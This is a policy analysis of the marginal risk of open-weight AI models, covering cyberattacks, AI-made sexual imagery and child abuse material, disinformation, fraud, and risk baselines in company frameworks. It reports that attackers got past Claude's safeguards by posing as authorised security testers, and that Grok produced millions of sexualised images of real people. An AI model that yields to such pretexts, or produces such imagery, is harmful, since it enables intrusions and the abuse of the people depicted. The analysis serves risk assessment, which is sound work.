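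Z.ai made a similar but smaller effort with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access and tested and strengthened its controls. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but most organisations need longer to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. Once the weights were published, access to GLM-5.3 no longer gave the partners an advantage.

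The assumption therefore held for large software developers with early access, but much less clearly for everyone else. Keeping capable models closed gives defenders with early access a lead over attackers, but it can leave smaller defenders without those tools. A local council or a volunteer who maintains a small program was unlikely to be in a restricted scheme, so an open model may be the best tool available to them. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

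Early access can also help attackers. Whenever a defender fixes a flaw in open-source software, the fix is public, and attackers can use it with a model such as GLM-5.3 to target people who have not yet updated. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates. Organisations that install updates promptly benefit, but those that delay may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

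Firefox and Chrome now issue weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, since their exploits took less than two days. They suggest that developers keep fixes private until the update is ready. Even that may not be enough, because Mythos Preview could work out the Windows flaws from the finished product. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do this.

Kapoor and colleagues had also assumed that defenders would invest. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents and plans a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. A pilot that used AI to search government networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

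But the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also complained that organisations had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap". Even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that an existing update would have fixed. Better tools for finding flaws do little for organisations that don't install available updates.

### Has the balance between attack and defence changed?

In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues made nearly the same argument in 2024. The NCSC adds that defenders will benefit only with investment and disciplined use of the technology.

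Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, is less optimistic about the short term. He said AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in that period, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* similarly predicts that AI will improve defences in future but make weaknesses easier and faster to exploit in the meantime.

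These views are compatible if defenders are slow to adopt new tools. An attacker can try a new model the day it appears and lose little if it fails. A hospital has to test software before using it on a live network, because a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a ward's computers can do serious harm.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit can be misleading because defenders are finding far more flaws than before. Suppose attackers exploited 1.4% of recorded flaws every year. If the number of recorded flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would also double, from 700 to 1,400. Attackers would be no more likely to exploit any given flaw, but people would face twice as many exploited flaws.

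The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single victim and another against thousands. Many of the flaws found in 2026 are known only because defenders were looking for them, and some may be in programs that few people use. Attackers have had less time to exploit newly found flaws, so an early count can be too low.

When the NCSC published its review in early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered flaws. That supports the assumption that the balance would not change dramatically, at least up to the autumn. The support is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because an open model with GLM-5.3's abilities had been available for only about two months.

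The most capable models have also continued to improve. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged all organisations to reconsider their risk after two AI models solved the hardest simulated attack AISI had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), this simulation contained no planted flaw, unlike the network in which Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts.

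### Attacks on record since 2025

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware known as LAMEHUG. While running on a victim's computer, it used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting system information and documents. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

This is evidence that attackers used an open model, but only weak evidence of marginal risk. Competent hackers can write such commands themselves, and malware had collected the same kinds of information for years. The malware also reached Qwen through a hosting company, which could in principle have noticed the requests and blocked them. The attackers therefore did not use the property that most distinguishes open models from closed ones, which is that users can run them privately.

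The best-documented case of an AI model carrying out most of an attack involved a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work.

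Claude's safeguards did not prevent the campaign's attacks, so a group this skilled did not need an open model. However, because Claude is a closed service, Anthropic was able to detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had run an equally capable open model on its own machines, no AI company would have had records of its activity.

For the same reason, the public record probably overstates the role of closed models, and even a complete count of known incidents by type of model would be misleading.

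By autumn 2026, attackers had turned to ready-made tools. On 24 November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct an AI model through the stages of an attack, and most were intended for authorised security tests. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the intruders access for later activity (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

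Artex attracted the most attention of any framework. It was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC said attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the AI agents were using hacking tools a typical attacker would already have. The improvement was in speed, thoroughness and cost. The agents could now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years.

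Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks also generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

### What can explain the rise?

The NCSC's statement is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased, because the agency helps victims and sees incidents that never become public. It is less clear that the total number of attacks increased, since existing attackers may have switched to AI tools. Martin's report gives no figures that would distinguish additional attacks from this change in tools. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks, particularly noisy ones.

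It is harder to establish how much of any increase AI caused. The attackers used familiar tools on familiar weaknesses, so some of the attacks could have happened without AI. But if a search that once took a skilled person a week now takes a few minutes, attackers have reason to try organisations that were previously not worth the effort. The NCSC's account makes it likely that AI caused some of the rise, but gives no basis for estimating how much. The spread of free frameworks probably contributed too, since a model on its own needs a lot of setting up before it can carry out an attack.

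There is least evidence on whether open-weight models added to what closed models already allowed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, on 1 September, and the rise began that month, so the timing fits either equally well. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together and does not say how many attackers used each.

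Illegal resale of access to closed models makes the baseline, a world without open models, less safe. If every open model disappeared, some attackers would buy access from resellers instead. They would probably pay more, and they would risk losing access whenever a provider found and closed the reseller's accounts. The marginal risk from open models therefore comes from attackers who would give up without them, and from the extra attacks that the rest can afford because open models cost less. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

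The answer also depends on the kind of attack. Finding a forgotten password does not require the newest model, so an attacker could probably do it with an open model from 2025. By NTIA's strictest baseline, which includes open models already in circulation, a new release may add little to such attacks. The Firefox exploits, however, required abilities previously available only in closed models or to experts. GLM-5.3 most clearly added marginal risk there, although the attacks Epoch AI demonstrated were experiments rather than crimes.

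## Did sexual imagery, fraud and disinformation follow the expected pattern?

Sexual imagery largely followed the pattern that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. On one large forum studied in 2026, open models produced most of the AI-made sexual images and videos of real people that researchers could trace. Closed models were a less safe baseline than expected in one important case, when Grok, a closed chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days in the winter of 2025–26. The evidence on fraud and disinformation is thinner, and much of it shows people using open and closed models for similar purposes.

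### Image models made to depict real people

Kapoor and colleagues argued that open image generators add to the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) partly because users can fine-tune them to depict a specific person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt measured how common such models had become. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image generators, and labelled 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They found almost 35,000 models designed to depict identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they analysed more closely, 96% depicted women.

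Most of the creators used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. Training takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Download counts do not show how many abusive images people made, because some users may have made no sexual images and others thousands. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, and they inferred the creators' intentions from tags and descriptions. Many tags and descriptions indicated sexual use, although Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people.

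Civitai banned all content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a news article cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The ban could not remove copies that people already had. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes an archive that hosts AI models for sexual content that were removed from other sites. Of the models that forum users shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. The archive suggests that such specialised models are hard to remove once they are public, although Kapoor and colleagues had thought a crackdown on them feasible.

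Cui and colleagues also provide the best available estimate of how much AI-made sexual content comes from open models. They collected posts from the "Adult Requests" board of the anonymous forum 4chan between 27 January and 8 March 2026, and identified 15,902 such images and 8,203 such videos. They then used a commercial classifier to estimate which model had most likely produced each item. Of the images it could assess, the classifier attributed 42% to Stable Diffusion models and 15% to Flux. It attributed 67% of the videos to Wan and 7% to Hunyuan, which also have downloadable weights.

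Open model families therefore account for at least 57% of those images and 74% of the videos. The estimate excludes 2,363 photographs in which someone used AI only to remove a person's clothes, because the classifier often labels these as unaltered. The classifier also identifies the model but not where it ran. Wan can be downloaded or used through a hosted service, and a commercial "nudify" website could run an open model on its own servers.

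Non-celebrities made up 56% of the targets, compared with under 5% in earlier studies. Some of this difference arises because one of the main sites in earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. But the technology has also made private individuals easier to target. Fine-tuning a model requires a collection of photographs, whereas newer tools can make a sexual video from a single photograph.

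### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, publishes the longest series of figures. The table combines totals from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 image count is the two-year total minus the other figures.

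| AI-made material assessed as child sexual abuse | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | No figure |

The IWF found 40% more AI-made images in six months than in all of 2025, a figure that news coverage emphasised in October 2026. But 2025 was a low year for images, and the six-month total is still below the total for 2024. The increase in videos is much clearer. The IWF attributes it partly to the open video models released in 2025, which its analysts say offenders adopted immediately.

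The IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and that a single report can contain hundreds of images. These figures therefore don't measure how much material exists. AI-made images were about 1% of the abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. Some of the rest may also be AI-made, because analysts can sometimes recognise a synthetic image only if they know the victim and know that the scene never happened.

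None of the totals separates open models from closed ones, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models offenders' "tool of choice", because they run privately and accept any request. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised models on one dark web forum, some trained to depict known victims. Some forums ban members who try to make abuse material with cloud services such as Grok, for fear that the provider could trace them.

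Offenders avoid closed services because they fear monitoring, even where the refusals are weak, and open models give them an alternative. This is evidence of marginal risk relative to closed models. However, it comes from communities that care a great deal about anonymity. Teenagers who use an app to make nude pictures of a classmate do not discuss their methods on the dark web, and they may behave differently.

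British children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The children believed someone had faked or manipulated the images, but some may not have been made with AI, and the figures do not identify the tools used.

### Grok and the assumption of working safeguards

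Grok runs on xAI's servers, and people can use it inside Musk's social network X. At the end of December 2025, xAI introduced a feature that let users alter a photograph on X by replying to it with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the result publicly.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to the Times, Grok had produced more such images within days than other websites held in their whole collections of sexualised deepfakes.

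The larger estimate needs some caution because the campaign group used an AI tool to classify a sample of images and did not look at the prompts behind them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group therefore could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of over 20,000 Grok images, found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The 4chan study counted only sexually explicit material on a single board, so its 24,105 items cannot be set against Grok's three million to compare open and closed models.

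Even so, the episode contradicts the general assumption that closed image generators have effective safeguards. In 2023, before Grok could make images, Bommasani and colleagues called those safeguards comparatively effective. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, had warned against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. xAI had the technical means to refuse these requests but did not use them effectively. It had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August, according to TechSpot (2026), so sexual images were partly a product decision.

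Someone who wanted a picture of a neighbour in a bikini gained little from an open model in early January, because Grok would make one in seconds. An open model still added a great deal compared with a closed generator that refused. The marginal risk of open models for non-consensual intimate imagery therefore depends on which closed service they are compared with and when, so an analyst has to name both the service and the date.

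Because Grok was a hosted service, xAI could still change it. On 9 January it restricted image editing on X to paying users. Futurism (2026) reports that those users could still undress people in images, and that Grok's website still produced explicit images for free. On 14 January, X restricted edits that undressed real people. By then more than two weeks had passed, and several governments had begun investigations. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that on 15 January X still hosted 29 of the 101 images of children in the campaign group's sample.

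Building Grok's image generator into a social network probably mattered more than whether its weights were public. Users needed no software, skill or separate place to publish, and the target of an image could often see it immediately. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had treated making and distributing NCII as separate stages, with somewhat better defences against distribution. Grok combined the two stages, and the company responsible for removing the images was under the same ownership as the company producing them.

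### Influence operations that run their own models

Russian propagandists have used an open model in the way critics of open release predicted. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes a covert network that had set up more than 300 fake websites that year, mostly posing as local news outlets. The company concluded that the network probably generated articles with a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for.

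The evidence came largely from the operators' own mistakes and statements. Some articles still contained text the model had generated about its instructions, including one that gave the model's knowledge cutoff date. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom Recorded Future identifies as the operator, mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model at a public meeting. He also let a French television crew film a script that starts software for running models locally.

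Running an open model freed the network from Western companies that could have closed its accounts. The network could already produce text in bulk, since Recorded Future (2024) had found generative AI and more than 1,000 invented journalists on its websites the year before. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this contributed to the errors that exposed the network. The likely models have about eight billion parameters and date from 2024, so this kind of misuse did not depend on how far open models lagged behind the frontier.

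CopyCop's audience was small compared with its output. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. A few stories spread, and Recorded Future says they routinely reached levels three and four on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations on six levels by how far they spread beyond their original audience. Level four means a story has reached the mainstream media.

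The stories that spread typically relied on faked videos, forged documents and invented whistleblowers, and on sympathetic influencers who repeated them. The language model mainly filled the websites with ordinary news to make them look genuine. This fits the argument by Bommasani and colleagues that distribution limits disinformation more than writing does. But Recorded Future's levels describe how far a story travelled, not whether it changed anybody's mind. The company also sells services for tracking such networks, so it has a reason to stress their importance.

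Propagandists have used closed models too. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert operations that used its models, with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. None scored above level two on the same scale. Two years later, Anthropic (2026) included state propaganda institutions among the users it described in a report on misuse of Claude.

CopyCop's higher scores are not evidence that open models make propaganda more persuasive. The network already had influencers willing to spread its stories, and different organisations assigned the scores. The comparison suggests that an operation's contacts matter more than its choice of model, although six cases are too few to establish this.

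### Phishing, fraud and voice cloning

The clearest trial of AI-written phishing used closed models. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked the link in generic phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and 54% for emails that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had researched and written automatically. The models therefore matched skilled people at a task that normally takes time for every victim.

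The trial did not test an open model, so it cannot measure marginal risk directly. Open models had caught up with GPT-4o by the end of 2024, so an attacker could probably get similar results from one today. But safeguards did not stop the closed models from writing the trial's emails, so open models may still add little risk here.

Bommasani and colleagues had expected malware filters to limit the damage from phishing. But a phishing link can lead to a fake login page instead of malware, and many frauds only require the victim to send money, which malware filters do little to prevent. Anthropic's report, for example, includes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

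Criminals also buy ready-made tools, some built on open models and some on closed ones. "WormGPT" began as the name of one chatbot for criminals and became a label for several. *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (Greig, 2025) reports on versions based on Grok, a closed model, and Mixtral, an open one. Cato Networks (2025) investigated another service, Nytheon AI, whose operators had assembled it from several open models, including a modified Llama 3.2. Advertisements for these tools show that sellers expect to find customers, but not how much those customers steal or whether the tools are better than an ordinary chatbot.

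Bommasani and colleagues also thought that closed providers could deter some voice-cloning fraud, but some providers have built few protections. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had consented and only required users to tick a box. As with Grok, the closed products against which open models are compared were less safe than they could have been.

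In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked the voices and faces of colleagues. Public accounts do not identify the software they used. Fraud victims rarely know what tools were used against them, so total fraud losses cannot show whether open models made a difference.

### How equal misuse can produce unequal counts

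OpenAI and Anthropic can find misuse in their own records and report it. Misuse of a model on a private computer becomes public only when police seize files, someone leaks information or, as with CopyCop, the operators make a mistake.

This can strongly distort the record. Suppose 100 groups spread propaganda with closed models, another 100 do so with downloaded models, and every group does the same amount of harm. The developers of the closed models detect 40 groups and publish 20 of the cases. Four of the groups using downloaded models leave a clue that identifies the model, and investigators publish two of those cases. The public record then contains ten times as many cases for closed models, although both sets of groups did equal harm.

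Now suppose that 500 groups use downloaded models and are exposed at the same rate. Investigators would publish ten cases, still half the number for closed models, even though open models were misused five times as much. Correcting for this would require knowing what share of misuse becomes public for each kind of model, which is unknown.

For sexual imagery, the evidence can overstate or understate the share of offenders who use open models. IWF analysts learn about tools from dark web forums, where some of the rules exclude cloud services, so they may see more use of open models than is typical of all offenders. But they cannot see models and images that offenders keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. Grok's images were unusually easy to count because Grok posted them in public. Images made in its separate app were not public, although Indicator reported that the IWF found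 people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

Closed companies can also limit what outsiders see. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it. A company that publishes nothing about misuse may appear safer than one that investigates and reports it.

Researchers can avoid part of the bias by collecting the harmful material first and tracing it to a model, as Cui and colleagues did on 4chan. Their method does not need a developer's cooperation, but it covers only what people post publicly, and the classifier may recognise some models better than others. The method is also much harder to apply to text, because a short article or phishing email usually contains no reliable sign of which model wrote it.

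## Does comparison with existing models hide a growing total risk?

If developers compare each new open-weight model only with the last one, every release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. This objection became more pressing as open models improved and developers began to justify releases by pointing to rival open models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Transformer's opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that OpenAI's approach relied on a baseline that keeps changing.

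Critics often call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) described two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies used these baselines inconsistently, and warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk became unacceptable.

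*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepted that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful. But it argued that developers must not make an open release depend on a comparison with their previous open release.

### One release against three baselines

An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a certain kind of attacker succeeds 5% of the time in 2024, and ten open-weight releases each add two percentage points, so that the attacker succeeds 25% of the time after the tenth. Suppose also that an equally capable closed model is available at each stage, and its safeguards block four fifths of the help it could give.

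| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added since the previous release | Added since 2024 | Added compared with the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points | 1.6 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| Tenth | 25% | 2 points | 20 points | 16 points |

The tenth release adds 2, 20 or 16 points, depending on the baseline. If a developer releases only models that add three points or fewer, all ten pass when each is compared with the previous release, but the second already fails against either of the other baselines.

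Each baseline measures a different effect. Comparison with the previous release shows what would change if the developer withheld the new model while all others stayed available. Comparison with 2024 shows the combined effect of all releases since then. Comparison with the closed model shows what an attacker gains from having the weights instead of using a service with safeguards, assuming no other open model would serve the same purpose.

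A fixed baseline is a poor guide to whether a particular model should be released. With an eleventh model identical to the tenth, the attacker's chance of success would also be 20 points above its 2024 level, but withholding that model would still leave the chance at 25%.

Reporting relative increases can hide the growth further. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for harms that existed before AI, but only if analysts state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the first and tenth releases each add two percentage points to the attacker's chance, but the first is a 40% increase (from 5% to 7%) and the tenth is under 9% (from 23% to 25%). A developer reporting relative increases would therefore seem to be adding less risk each time.

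Raman and colleagues warned that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. This would happen if each release were allowed to raise the risk by a proportion of its current level. At 10% per release, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6. If each release instead adds a fixed amount, as in the table, the risk grows linearly.

### What the 2024 framework allowed

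The second step of the framework by Kapoor and colleagues is to record the existing risk without open models, so the framework does not start from the previous open model. The fourth step allows several baselines. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete guide to release decisions.

An analyst who completed the second step for every release in the example would have to record the 5% starting point, and anyone reading the analyses in order could see the total rise. Meta, OpenAI and Reflection AI all left that step incomplete in their studies. The objection therefore applies more to how developers have used marginal risk than to the framework itself. But the framework sets no limit on total risk, so an analyst could report the rise accurately and still have no rule for when releases should stop.

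The objection applies more directly to NTIA's test for restricting weights, which counted earlier open models as part of the baseline.

### If an equal model is already available

Defenders of the comparison with existing models can reply that it reflects what a developer can change. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another prevents little harm because attackers use the available one. The developer still gives up the benefits of releasing its own.

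The reply is strong when the two models are equal, but that is hard to establish. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that must hold before a company can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to a second open release. A famous company's model may reach people who had never heard of the first one, and a model that runs on cheaper hardware may reach people who could not run the first. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.

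Accidents need separate treatment because their number depends on how many people use a model. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms additional people, even though the first was already available.

### When developers rely on each other's releases

The reply is much weaker when the comparable model has not been released yet. Suppose that three developers each have an unreleased model that would raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 25%, and nothing comparable is public. Each developer expects the other two to release, concludes that its own release will add no risk, and goes ahead. The attacker's chance of success rises by 20 percentage points, an increase that none of the developers counted as its own.

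Each developer's prediction came true only because the others reasoned the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned in 2024 that if companies take into account the risk from competitors' expected models, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will.

Withholding a model is more valuable when its developer is unsure whether the others will release theirs. If each of the other two developers has an independent 50% chance of releasing, there is a 25% chance that neither does. In that case, the third developer prevents a 20-point rise by withholding its model, so withholding reduces the expected rise by five points. Even if another developer releases six months later, defenders have had six more months to prepare.

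Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning with a legal problem about asbestos. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four mines. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm the owners caused together.

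The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral version of this argument, that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own. One commenter replied that there are three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. That holds if the risks add up, but not if they overlap. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

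A single cautious developer may therefore achieve very little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers would soon have had alternatives. This is a reason for developers to agree on a common limit, not evidence that the releases were harmless. A common limit would prevent the whole 20-point rise in the example.

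### What changes near the frontier

Withholding a model well behind the frontier changes little, because open models can usually do the same things already. If a model is close to the frontier, the only others that can match it may be closed, and the marginal risk of releasing it then depends mainly on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attacker in the example gets full help from the closed model half the time and none otherwise, the attacker succeeds 15% of the time with that model. The tenth open release then adds 10 percentage points instead of 16.

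The lag between closed and open models also becomes more important, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose defenders with early access to a closed model can lower an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point a month. If the equivalent open model arrives after a year, the chance will have fallen from 25% to 13%, but if it arrives after three months, only to 22%. The same open model can therefore add more risk if it follows the closed one sooner.

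The Interconnects blog post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which is generally sympathetic to open models, called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing". It argued that this lets people monitor the frontier while a useful open ecosystem thrives. Most lags measured in 2026 were at or below the short end of that range, so defenders had less time than the argument assumes.

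Open releases can also help defenders directly. In an open letter in August, Microsoft (2026) argued that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers, and that closed models are not inherently safe because people can breach or misuse them. If each release in the example also helped defenders enough to offset one and a half percentage points of the increase, the attacker's chance after ten releases would be 10%, not 25%. This is a good reason to count defences when measuring the total risk, but the total still needs to be measured, because a developer looking at one release at a time would not notice if defenders stopped keeping up.

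In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines says that its release policy takes into account both the model and how ready the surrounding ecosystem's defences are. The company says it uses staged releases and support for defenders to improve that readiness.

### The International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, presents marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models, but warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. It also says the effect of a release on later risk is difficult to estimate.

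The January 2025 edition had already given this warning and proposed that companies or regulators first fix a stable level of tolerable risk, then compare the marginal risk with it. In the worked example, a 15% limit on the attacker's chance of success would allow the first five releases and stop the sixth, even though the sixth adds no more risk than the others. The 2025 edition did not suggest a level, and the 2026 edition's chapter on open-weight models does not repeat the proposal.

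Companies had made little progress towards such a limit by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 companies it assessed below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still used inconsistent baselines, which could allow total risk to grow undetected.

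### Company clauses about rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives the versions then in force.

| Company | How rivals' models can affect its decisions |
|---|---|
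| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures. It would then urge the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase overall risk. |
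| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities. |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift over available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | Considers uplift over public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

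Meta's rule is the most vulnerable to mutual reliance. If three companies have equally capable models, the attack could happen without any one of them, so none would count as critical. Anthropic's clause also allows it to act on what a rival is about to do. OpenAI's conditions are stricter, because the rival must already have acted and OpenAI must remain the more careful of the two. Even so, a company with such a clause could respond to one careless developer by being only slightly more careful itself.

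These clauses mostly concern safeguards on a company's own models, but an open release could trigger them, since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. If a company then relaxed its own safeguards, later comparisons could be distorted. Suppose that after the tenth release, the closed developer in the example relaxes its safeguards so that they block two fifths of the help instead of four fifths. An attacker using the closed model now succeeds 17% of the time, up from 9%. The open model appears to add 8 points instead of 16, even though only the closed model has changed.

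Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, and it knows much less about rivals' models. Open models are easier to assess because anyone can download and test them. The companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

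Williams and colleagues do not describe any company using one of these clauses to lower its safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic have instead tightened access to their most capable models.

### The November 2026 framework

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, offer the most detailed procedure for open releases. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They still compare a model with existing tools and closed models, and accept that it adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but they do not base the release decision on that comparison alone.

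Developers must re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, design, tools or form of release. They should also periodically review whether cumulative growth in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. A rival's release does not trigger re-testing, so the periodic review is the main protection against total risk that grows across several companies.

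The framework also sets "red lines", outcomes the authors consider unacceptable. A developer must suspend a release if the model crosses one, whatever rivals have done. This resembles the stable limit that the 2025 safety report called for, but the decision still involves a broad judgement. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh how capable the model could become after hostile fine-tuning, who might use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm, but they give no formula for combining these factors.

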